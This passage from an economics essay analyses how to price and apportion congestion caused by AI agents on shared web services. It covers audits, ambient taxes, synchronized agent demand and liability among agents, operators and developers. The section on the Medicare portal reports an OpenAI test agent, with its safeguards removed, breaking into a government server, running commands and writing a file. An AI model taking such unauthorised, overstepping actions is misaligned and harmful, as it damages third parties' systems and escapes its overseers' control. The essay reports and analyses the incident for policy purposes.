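| 5 cents per unit of load | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 cents per request | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 cent per request plus 0.4 cents per record | 5 | 41 | 1.4 |
| 5 cents per request or 0.5 cents per record, whichever is higher | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Adding a charge per record works well if agents can only use bulk requests. They pay 4.1 cents per unit, load settles at 590, and the service keeps 97 percent of its possible value. But if agents can do the same work through difficult searches, they pay 0.14 cents per unit, load rises to 986, and the value falls to 138 cents, which is less than under the plain charge per request. This happens because the host lowered its price per request to accommodate the charge per record, which made difficult searches cheaper.

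Charging whichever amount is higher avoids that mistake, because it never lowers the charge for a request. But it can overcharge harmless requests. A request for 100 short records already in the server's cache might cause almost no load but would still cost 50 cents.

A government could instead put a charge on the computation that runs the agents. A few developers and data centres would pay it, and they already meter what they sell. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* lists taxes on inputs among the options economists have considered for pollution that regulators can't trace to its source, such as fertiliser washing off fields. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, explains why such charges can be poorly targeted. A tax on the soil a farm loses ignores where the soil goes, and the land that erodes most isn't necessarily the land that pollutes rivers.

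A charge on computation has the same weakness as a token tax. Suppose that nine-tenths of all computation never touches a shared server, and each unit of the remaining tenth does 10 cents of harm. A uniform charge equal to the average harm would be 1 cent per unit. Operators would pay that 1 cent even on harmless computation, and would pay only a tenth of the harm done by the rest. The charge is hard to avoid, but it gives operators no reason to shift their computation away from shared servers.

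### Random audits

If measuring every request is impractical, a host can measure a few. Suppose it keeps the charge of 5 cents per request and measures the true load of one request in a hundred, chosen at random. If the sender of that request has underpaid, the sender owes a hundred times the shortfall. A request with ten units of load should have cost 50 cents, so the sender has a 1 percent chance of owing another 4,500 cents. That averages 45 cents per request, the same amount the sender saved by packing ten units into one request.

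The same rule works for a packing trick that the host has never seen, because the audit measures load directly. The host also spends only a hundredth of what it would cost to meter every request. But small users face more risk. An operator that sends 10,000 packed requests can expect about 100 audits, and will usually pay a total penalty within 20 percent of the average. A household's assistant that sends one such request has a 1 percent chance of a 45-dollar bill for what may have been an honest mistake. The audit also fails, as other penalties do, if abandoning the account costs the operator less than paying the penalty.

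A host can sample live traffic on its own server, so an agent has no sign that it is being inspected. The officials who tested Volkswagen's cars did not have this advantage.

Audits also depend on the auditor. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015) examined Ukrainian projects that claimed credits for clearing piles of coal waste. Their claimed savings equalled about 12 percent of the country's emissions, which the study described as highly implausible. One firm carried out 99 percent of the verifications and addressed none of the many problems the study found. In another group of projects, an auditor said the technology was often too specialised for auditors to judge whether a company's data were credible. A host that audits its own traffic understands its server, but it also collects the penalties, so operators would want a way to appeal.

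### Charging everyone for the total

The last repair does away with individual measurement. Segerson proposed it for rivers, where an official can measure the pollution in the water but can't tell which farm it came from. Karp calls it an ambient tax. Each suspected polluter pays

t × (x − x̄)

where x is the total pollution, x̄ is the target and t is a rate that can differ between polluters. When pollution is below the target, the formula is negative and each of them receives money. A fixed penalty for exceeding the target can replace this payment or add to it.

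For the shared service, the host would measure total load and set the target at 500 units. With 99 equal senders, the right rate is 4.95 cents, the same as under an ordinary charge. Because the host no longer counts requests, a sender that adds one unit of load raises its own bill by 4.95 cents however it packs that unit. If everyone responds as intended, load stays at 500 and nobody pays anything.

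But every sender pays for the whole excess. If load reaches 510, each owes about 50 cents a second and the 99 together owe about 4,900 cents, although the extra load does only about 50 cents of harm. The host could divide the bill so that payments add up to the harm, but then each sender would pay only about a ninety-ninth of the damage it causes and would go back to overusing the service. Segerson accepts that total payments won't match total damage, because charging each polluter for the whole excess gives it the full incentive to cut back.

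The host's payments to senders can be just as large. Segerson warns that subsidies could far exceed the benefit of cleaner water, since each polluter gets credit for the entire improvement. Agents could easily exploit this by colluding. If all 99 senders agreed to stop, the host would owe them about 2,450 dollars a second. Idle copies would also earn money, as under Andrei and Garlappi's scheme. A host could avoid these payments by using only the fixed penalty, but senders would still pay when others caused the excess.

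Chance makes this worse as the population grows. Suppose human readers' visits raise or lower total load by a typical 50 units each second, independently of other seconds. The host adds up the charges and credits over an hour, so many of them cancel out.

| Equal senders | Worth of each sender's requests per hour | Typical random swing in its hourly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $11,250 | $131 |
| 99 | $909 | $148 |
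| 100,000 | $0.90 | $150 |

Each sender bears the entire fluctuation, so the swing in its bill hardly changes as the number of senders grows, but its requests are worth less. Eight large crawling companies could treat the swing as a minor business expense, whereas a household whose assistant gains 90 cents an hour from the service could not accept a bill that rises or falls by 150 dollars because of strangers' visits. Real traffic would produce larger swings, because busy seconds tend to cluster. The host could reduce the swings by adjusting the target for the number of human readers, if it could tell human readers from agents.

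## What if all agents react to the same price at once?

Agents that watch the same price and respond to it together can cause large swings in load, even if traffic from human readers is steady and the host calculates the price correctly.

Suppose the host of the shared service updates its charge once a minute. The marginal external cost in the example is a hundredth of a cent for each request per second, so the host divides the last minute's load by 100 and charges that many cents. Agents then send requests until another one is worth no more than the charge, which gives

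next load = 1,000 − last load

A load of 500 requests a second brings a charge of 5 cents, which keeps the load at 500. A load of 600 brings a charge of 6 cents, which cuts the load to 400. The charge then drops to 4 cents, the load returns to 600, and the cycle repeats forever. This swing wastes only 4 percent of the possible gain. But if access has been open and the load is 1,000 when the host starts charging, the load alternates between 1,000 and zero, and nobody gains anything in either minute.

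A steeper rule, such as a charge of load/50 − 5 cents, is worse. The charge is also 5 cents at a load of 500, but every error doubles each minute.

| Minute | Charge of load/100, all agents adjust | Charge of load/50 − 5, all agents adjust | Charge of load/100, a random half adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 510 | 600 |
| 1 | 400 | 480 | 500 |
| 2 | 600 | 540 | 500 |
| 3 | 400 | 420 | 500 |
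| 4 | 600 | 660 | 500 |
| 5 | 400 | 180 | 500 |

In the last column, half the agents keep sending what they sent before, and the other half overreact as usual. The two halves average out to exactly 500.

Let f be the share of agents that adjust each minute, and let k be the strength of the joint response, meaning how many requests all the agents together would cut for each request above 500. An excess of x requests then becomes

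x × (1 − f × (1 + k))

a minute later. It dies out only if f × (1 + k) is less than 2. When everyone adjusts at once, k has to be below 1, but it is 1 under the first rule and 2 under the steeper one. With half the agents adjusting, even the steeper rule is stable, because the excess halves each minute. Delay can undo this. If the host's load figures are one minute older, the steeper rule swings forever again, even with only half the agents adjusting.

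### Electricity prices and cheap hours

Wholesale electricity markets in most of the United States set a new price every five minutes. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, studied what would happen if households paid that price directly. The market operator knows what power costs to produce but not what it is worth to each household. In the simplest version of their model, the operator assumes that demand in the next five minutes will equal demand in the last five and sets the price accordingly, which creates the same loop as in the request example.

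They proved that the market settles if consumers' price elasticity is always smaller than producers'. Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1 percent change in price. In the request example, the host's pricing rule takes the place of the producers, and at 500 requests the ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers' is 1 under the first rule and 2 under the steeper one. Their upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is ten times as high at a ratio of 0.95 as at 0.5. A ratio above 1 is a warning sign, but one of their markets is stable even though its ratio reaches 2 at some prices.

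Simulated markets were more volatile when more of the demand responded to price. In one simulated day, 7.5 percent of average demand did not respond, and the market was 51 times as volatile as it would have been if nobody had responded. In another, 70 percent did not respond, and the market was 2.3 times as volatile. Other assumptions also differed between the two, but further simulations that varied the unresponsive share showed the same pattern. If a website tests a fast-moving price while few of its visitors are agents, problems could therefore remain hidden until agents make up most of its traffic.

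A price set by a fixed timetable can't respond to the load in this way, but it can cause a rush when the cheap period begins. In *Residential Demand Response* (2016), Matteo Muratori and Giorgio Rizzoni simulated homes whose appliances and electric cars automatically drew power at the cheapest times. Simple cheap-hour tariffs produced pronounced "rebound peaks", because every home's software started them at the same moment. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (2024), Megan Bailey, David Brown and colleagues found a similar effect among car owners in a Canadian field experiment. Cheap night rates moved charging out of the evening but concentrated it later.

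The same could happen on a website. Suppose 1,000 operators each have 600 requests that can wait, and the charge drops from 5 cents to 1 cent at midnight. If they all send their requests in the first second, 600,000 requests reach a service that works best at 500 a second. If they spread them evenly over the next hour, the service would receive about 167 a second.

### Routers and share traders

Programs can synchronize even without a shared price. Routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, regularly send each other updates about which routes are open. Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson investigated why connections between Berkeley and MIT were losing packets every 90 seconds, and traced the losses to routers that were all sending updates at the same time. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994), they explained how this happens even if the routers start at different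 times. If a router receives an update while preparing its own, it finishes handling both before resetting its timer, so the two routers' timers restart together. Other routers then join them in the same way. Adding a little randomness to the timers did not always prevent this, so Floyd and Jacobson suggested choosing each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual length.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the two US market regulators, a mutual fund had started a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth.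 In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes, until an automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall.

The programs in this account did not all follow the same rule. The fund's program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume came from other programs reacting to the sales. The exchange's owner disputed how much the fund's order mattered, and US prosecutors later blamed a London trader's fake orders for part of the crash. Tomašev and colleagues propose a virtual currency for AI agents, partly to keep a crash among the agents from spreading to the rest of the economy.

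### Are language-model agents more alike than people?

When two copies of a model receive the same prompt, each possible answer has the same probability for both. They may still answer differently, because models choose their words partly at random. But if one answer has a probability close to 100 percent, almost all of a thousand copies will give that answer.

Even a weak tendency to agree matters in a large group. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of total demand as

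N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of agents, p is the chance that each one sends a request, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With 1,000 independent agents and p at one half, the total typically varies by about 16 requests around its average of 500. With a correlation of only 0.1, it varies by about 159.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports tests in which 16 copies of a model each had one job to run on either of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two, so a well-coordinated group would have finished in two rounds. In one test, copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A first. The ten that A rejected all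 switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In the main test, nine agents had one round left. They learned that server A, which had been down, had just completed a job. Together the servers could handle eight of the nine jobs, but GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, so the servers completed only about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server, and fewer than five jobs were completed. If each agent had chosen A with 74 percent probability, the servers would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

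The researchers then tested four of the models with a random number in the prompt and no instructions on how to use it. Either all nine agents in a group saw the same number, or each saw a different one.

| Model | Jobs completed without a number | With the same number for all | With different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
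| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's agents chose A about as often with shared numbers (160 of 216 decisions) as with different ones (158 of 216). But no group with a shared number completed all eight jobs, compared with nine of the 24 groups with different numbers. This is strong evidence that the loss came from agents making the same choice at the same time. The conditions also favoured finding such a loss, because the agents had identical prompts and no second chance. When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents another round, or cut the number of jobs to what A could handle alone, the loss disappeared for both models they tested.

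How software presents information can also determine whether agents synchronize. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. For Claude agents, the result was the reverse when the agents strongly influenced one another. The wording of a price notice might therefore matter as much as the price.

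*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with people, in a route-choice experiment. After a warning about other drivers, the agents all anticipated the same thing and kept one road congested, while people given the same warning took the emptier road. Agents can sometimes learn to spread out. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites a 20-day experiment in which agents settled into a split between two routes that made travel times equal.

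Other evidence suggests that copies of a model vary more than Ezaki's results imply. Willis and colleagues had each model write hundreds of strategies for a shared resource. Two strategies from the same model and attitude differed, on average, 0.9 to 1.5 times as much as two random sets of responses. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that trading agents often made different decisions under identical market conditions, although it used the old model GPT-4o mini and varied how the agents gathered and processed information. Such differences in setup may be typical of real deployments, where operators write their own instructions.

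Agents may also behave alike even when their operators choose models from different developers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If that figure refers to the variance of their average, the formula above implies a correlation of nearly 0.7.

Similar behaviour does not always cause trouble in markets. In a simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found weaker price bubbles among older models than is usual among people. When an asset is underpriced, it helps if everyone notices and buys, whereas on a crowded server each agent does better by choosing differently from the rest. The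 same can be true of traders when they all try to sell at once. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, calls such correlated exits "mechanistically plausible" but doesn't show that language models have caused one.

Using a mix of models may not solve the problem either. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that it made overload more frequent when the resource was scarce. Agents can also overload a service by requesting it too often. In Mori and Johnson's experiment, where four agents shared two places, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent, compared with 31.25 percent for coin flips. They attribute the overload to similar reasoning, but they found little correlation between agents' choices in the groups where every agent had the same personality. The runs with larger and smaller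 models also differed in ways other than model size.

Older programs can behave even more alike than language models, since two copies of a simple timer do exactly the same thing. But a programmer can read the timer's rule and add a random delay. With a language model, nobody knows in advance whether adding a number will spread the agents out, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol, or do nothing, as it did for Claude Haiku 5.5.

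### Spreading out the response

The simplest remedy is a random delay. British rules that took effect in 2022 require home car chargers to wait a random period of up to ten minutes by default before they start or stop charging, although the owner can override it. A few minutes matter little for a car that charges overnight, but they could make an agent miss out on a concert ticket. If the low-priced places can run out, operators gain by skipping the delay, so the delay works best in software that they can't easily change or in the host's own queue.

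Asking a model to act randomly is less reliable than having a program do it. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 and told those with a number below 0.22 to use server B. The rest could choose freely. This raised Claude Haiku 5.5's average from 6 jobs to 7.33 but lowered GPT-6 Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many Luna agents with higher numbers also chose B. When the rule also assigned everyone else to A, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs.

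A host can also create differences between senders by refusing some requests at random before it is full. Floyd and Jacobson proposed this for routers in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance* (1993). When a full buffer drops packets from many TCP senders at once, they all slow down and then speed up together. Random early detection, or RED, starts dropping a few packets when the average queue passes a threshold, and drops more as the queue grows. Different senders therefore slow down at different moments, and those that send the most are the most likely to lose a packet. However, some requests fail while there is still room for them. The thresholds are hard to set, and many network operators have left RED switched off.

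Muratori and Rizzoni addressed rebound peaks by giving groups of homes different price schedules, so that the cheap hours didn't start for everyone at once. If a website does the same and charges one operator 4 cents per request and another 6, the first may send a request worth 4.5 cents while the second holds back one worth 5.5. An operator with several accounts could also send its traffic through whichever is cheapest at the moment.

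### Slower prices, bookings and hard limits

Making the price rise more gradually with load reduces the swings while treating all agents alike. If the host charges 2.5 cents plus load/200, a load of 600 goes to 450, then 525, then 487.5, and eventually settles at 500. However, the charge adjusts too little when demand really changes. If each request becomes worth 2 cents more, load settles at 633 instead of the best level of 600. In this example, that error loses only 11 of a possible 3,600 cents a second, which is worth accepting to avoid endless swings.

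Averaging the load over several minutes also helps in some cases. With the original charge of load/100, a two-minute average is enough to end the swing, but with the steeper rule the swing continues. Roozbehani and colleagues found a similar limit in their electricity market. Once the elasticity ratio passed about 1.05, averaging past demand could no longer steady the market from every starting point, but at ratios up to about 3 it could still steady a market that started near the balance point. Averaging also delays the charge's response to a real burst of traffic.

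The host can avoid the lag by auctioning bookings for the next minute at a single price, which would then reflect demand for that minute rather than the previous one. But agents would have to know their needs in advance, and those that can negotiate with many sites in parallel may book places at several and use only one. To discourage this, the host would have to charge for unused bookings, which would also penalise agents whose plans change for good reasons.

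A host can keep a hard limit as a backup whichever pricing rule it uses, because a cap is safer than a charge near a server's breaking point. A limit of 600 requests a second would cut off the peak of 660 in the table, but it would not prevent the drop to 180 afterwards. The five-second pause in the flash crash was a limit of this kind, and US regulators later introduced price bands that can pause trading in individual shares.

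Refused agents usually try again. For example, 1,000 requests might arrive in one second and the host might turn away 400. If those 400 agents all wait exactly one second, they come back together, on top of any new traffic. Doubling the wait after each refusal doesn't separate them if they all double it at the same time, so each agent's wait also needs a random part.

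## Who should pay: agent, operator or developer?

A charge, hard limit or random wait changes traffic only if it affects someone who can change what an agent does. When an agent adds to congestion on a website, the host could bill the agent, the operator that deployed it, or the developer that trained its model.

In a competitive market, the choice may make no difference. Suppose developers sell model access at cost, for 1 cent per request, and the host charges another 5 cents per request. If the operator owes the charge, it pays 1 cent to the developer and 5 to the host. If the developer owes it, the price of model access rises to 6 cents, because no developer can sell below cost for long. A request costs the operator 6 cents either way, so it sends the same number of requests. Economists distinguish the incidence of a tax, meaning who ends up poorer, from who hands over the money.

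When developers can't expand supply at a constant cost, they and operators share the burden of a charge. If a 1 percent price rise makes developers offer 1 percent more and operators buy 3 percent less, operators bear a quarter of a small charge and developers bear three-quarters, regardless of which of them is legally required to pay it.

This result requires the operator to pay the charge on each request. Many people instead pay a flat monthly subscription for an assistant. If a developer with 1,000 equal subscribers recovers a 5-cent charge by raising everyone's subscription, the person whose assistant sends one more request pays 0.005 cents of it and the other subscribers pay the rest. Although the developer passes on the whole charge, its subscribers have almost as little reason to limit their requests as under open access.

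Governments could tax developers, deployers or data-centre owners. To choose between them, Faivre and Cen advise asking who should bear the burden, which tax is easiest to run, and whether the taxpayer and the quantity taxed together create the right incentives.

| | Can it change the behaviour? | Can the host find it? | Does it have assets? | Is its use cheap to meter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | It picks each step, but may ignore the price | Only by an account or signature | None of its own | Yes, request by request |
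| Operator | It sets the task, the budget and the number of copies | Often not, if requests are unsigned | Anything from a household's savings to a large firm's capital | Yes, if the host can link its agents |
| Developer | It can retrain or limit every copy it serves | Usually | Usually large | Tokens are, but the load on other people's servers is not |

### Charging the agent

A price affects an agent's choices only if it enters the agent's goal or its budget. Suppose an operator tells an agent to find the cheapest flight on a site that charges the operator 5 cents per search. The agent runs 100 more searches and finds a fare that is 2 dollars lower. It has followed its instructions, but the extra searches cost 5 dollars, so the operator is 3 dollars worse off. The operator can prevent this by telling the agent to minimize the total cost of the fare and the searches.

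A spending limit is cruder because it can work as a quota rather than a price. An agent with 50 cents to spend can run ten searches, and it may run all ten even if the last few are useless, because it has no reason to save the money.

Fines also give a party too little reason to be careful if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause, because it can't lose more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an agent has 20 dollars and wants to keep it. It has a 2 percent chance of doing 1,000 dollars of damage, and a precaution costing 5 dollars would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 10 dollars of harm on average, so it is worth taking. But it saves the agent only 1 percent of 20 dollars, or 20 cents, so the agent skips it, and raising the fine wouldn't change that.

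The agent would need 500 dollars in assets for the precaution to be worth taking. Under a negligence rule, which makes a party pay only if it was careless, 250 dollars would be enough, because the precaution would remove the whole 2 percent risk of having to pay. Shavell also found that parties with few assets take part in risky activities too often and buy too little insurance.

One option is to give agents assets so that they can pay. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), discuss treating agents as legal persons that people could sue and that would pay damages from their own property. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They mainly want to prevent conflict, since they think a system that gains from trading with people has something to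 lose by fighting them. An agent with savings it wanted to keep would also have a reason to avoid charges and fines.

That argument fits systems with lasting goals of their own better than an agent started to buy one ticket. It also lets the operator decide how much money the agent holds. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was hurt by a New York taxi whose owner, a company, had two cabs and the minimum insurance of 10,000 dollars. He alleged that Carlton held shares in ten such companies. The state's highest court held that the complaint, as written, was not enough to make Carlton pay personally. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to avoid liability in much the same way.

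A law could require every agent to hold enough money to cover the harm it might do. The operator would normally have to provide that money, so giving the agent legal standing would add little to requiring a deposit from the operator.

### Charging the operator

The operator decides whether a task is worth doing, how many copies work on it and when they should give up, and it knows better than anyone else what the result is worth. A Pigouvian charge is meant to influence those decisions, so the operator is the natural payer when the host can identify it.

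There is still reason to charge an operator that delegates work to an agent. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, a theoretical paper, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that an organisation can delegate a task to an agent while remaining responsible for the result. They add that rules written as instructions to agents often have no owner, version history or test record. A host that wanted to show that an operator had told its agents to retry without limit might find no record of that instruction.

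The host should count all of one operator's agents together, because the lower charge that suits large senders depends on the operator's whole share of the traffic. For an operator with a share s, the right charge in cents is

5 × (1 − s)

Two equal operators with 1,000 agents each should therefore pay 2.5 cents per request. A host that mistook them for 2,000 separate senders would charge almost 5 cents. Traffic would then fall to about 333 requests a second, and the total gain would be 11 percent below the maximum.

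Economists have argued over the same correction for airport fees. Jan Brueckner showed in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* (2002) that an airline with many flights at a crowded airport takes account of the delays it causes to its own planes, so it should pay only for the delays it causes to others. He called his own evidence from delay data "rudimentary". Joseph Daniel studied Minneapolis–St Paul in 1995 and concluded that the dominant airline there behaved as though it ignored delays to its own planes. Smaller airlines would take any busy slot it gave up, so it gained nothing by holding back.

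Both views can apply to AI agents. An operator that schedules its 1,000 copies centrally resembles Brueckner's airline. But if each copy pursues its own task without regard to the others, the discount is a mistake. At 2.5 cents, such copies would send 750 requests a second, and a quarter of the possible gain would be lost. The discount is also wrong if many small senders would use any capacity a large operator leaves free.

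Another difficulty is that a large user may notice that its own traffic changes its rate, as Brueckner and Erik Verhoef pointed out in *Manipulable Congestion Tolls* (2010). An operator that went from 40 to 50 percent of the traffic would cut its price on every request from 3 cents to 2.5. Its smaller rivals would pay more per request. A flat charge of 5 cents avoids both problems and gives up little of the possible gain unless one or two operators dominate the traffic.

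### Charging the developer

A developer can improve every copy of a model at once. Suppose better training would cost the developer 1 million dollars and save 10,000 operators 200 dollars each a year in charges and harm, or 2 million dollars in total. No single operator would pay for the training, but a developer that owed the full 2 million would. Charging operators might get the same result if they can tell which models incur lower charges and switch to them. Households probably can't tell, so the case for charging the developer is stronger for consumer assistants than for commercial crawlers.

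If the developer pays, it also has to know which customer caused each charge. If its own servers fetch the pages, it can record each request and add the host's charge to the right customer's bill. If the operator's program fetches them, the developer sees only tokens going in and out, which are a poor guide to the load on the host's server. It may then have to spread the charge over all its customers.

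This arrangement doesn't work for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and can't meter, update or recall it afterwards. A fee at release would have to be based on a guess about all later use, and it would burden a careful research group as much as a careless one. Governments could instead tax the data centres where these models run, but this would be poorly targeted, like any charge on computation. Faivre and Cen expect some companies to respond by moving computation to places that tax it less.

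### Paying first and recovering later

The party that is easiest to find can pay first without bearing the final cost if it has a right of recourse, which lets it recover the money from someone else. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply.

Suppose an agent's faulty retries do 10,000 dollars of damage, and an arbitrator assigns 70 percent of the fault to the operator's instructions and 30 percent to the model. The host collects the whole sum from the developer, which then recovers 7,000 dollars from the operator. If the operator has vanished, the developer bears the full loss. This gives the developer a reason to check its customers, limit new accounts and ask for deposits, which it can do more easily than a host such as a volunteer archive. It may also turn away small customers who have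 done nothing wrong.

A lawsuit over a 5-cent charge would cost more than it recovers, so the developer needs an automatic way to recover charges for ordinary use from the operator. It could list each host's charges on the operator's monthly bill. Unlike a higher subscription fee, this would also show the operator the price of each request.

For large and rare losses, the law could require insurance. In Shavell's problem, an operator with 20 dollars would have to buy cover for the full 1,000-dollar loss. An insurer that can check whether the operator takes the precaution would charge about 10 dollars with it and 20 without it, so the operator would gain by spending 5 dollars on the precaution. An insurer that can't check would charge 20 dollars regardless, and the operator would skip the precaution. Even then, the operator would run the agent only for tasks worth more than 20 dollars, which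 would prevent some harm.

Insuring agents is risky when many of them are copies of one model. If 10,000 operators each pay a 10-dollar premium against a 1 percent risk, the insurer takes in 100,000 dollars and expects about 100 claims of 1,000 dollars. But a faulty update could lead to claims on all 10,000 policies on the same day, for a total of 10 million dollars. Deposits avoid this problem because each operator has already put up the money, but most households could not afford a deposit large enough to cover the worst case.

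### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to find figures on Australian medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct what happened. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia). According to OpenAI's later notice, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

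OpenAI was both developer and operator here, so we can't learn from this case how to divide a bill between the two. Making the responsible party pay should have been easy, because one wealthy company had trained the model, set the task and removed the safeguards. Even so, the Australian government learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. The company noticed the breach in August and emailed an inbox for public tip-offs on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email the next day, confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

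Officials there and at the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, did the checking. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) asked how much staff time and outside help this had taken, and nobody could tell him. He argues that anyone estimating the time agents save should subtract the work they create for others. He also points out that AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim would need to calculate its losses.

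OpenAI did bear some costs. It was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on reviewing its agents' past activity and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This spending paid for finding incidents but did not cover the victims' work. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

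The owner's share of the fault is disputed. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) reported that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent might have gone where the site sent it. According to OpenAI's notice, however, the agent also ran instructions on the server and wrote a file to it, which goes beyond opening an unlocked page. Still, the portal was poorly protected, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself. Compensating owners for every loss would give them less reason to fix such faults.

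Prosecuting OpenAI looked difficult. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes the lawyer Blaine Hattie, who named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence. An agent can't legally have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove them in the company that deployed it, even if nobody had directed or foreseen what the agent did. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. It also says the agent broke no current law, though no court has ruled on that.

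On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is also considering an offence for companies that develop a model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by it. This would put the duty on the developer, even when another firm runs the agent.

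Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the economic reason in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the fine is 10 million dollars and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, a company that stays silent expects to lose 1 million. Charging slightly less than 1 million to companies that report gives them a reason to come forward and deters the breach almost as well. The victim also learns of the breach. The penalty and any compensation for the clean-up would together have to stay below 1 million, or the company would again have a reason to stay silent.

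None of this is law yet. A parliamentary committee has since published 46 recommendations of its own, including reporting deadlines, but Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that they don't change current law. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

### Where current law puts the bill

Courts don't make AI agents pay damages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer quoted in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, also doubts that a company can escape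 responsibility that way.

When agents overload a website, the agents' operator is the more likely defendant. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's auction listings. The crawler sent about 100,000 requests a day, under 2 percent of eBay's traffic, but the judge reasoned that others would follow if the court allowed it and that together they could overwhelm the site. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court limited such claims to cases of actual or threatened harm to the computer system or its use. Intel had complained about the time its staff spent on a former employee's mass emails, which the court did not count as such harm. A host in California therefore has a better claim if agents' requests slow its servers than if its staff lose time answering agents' messages.

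The appeals court's decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant also suggests that the operator should pay, because it treated the customer as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The court left open the case of a developer whose own servers contact the website.

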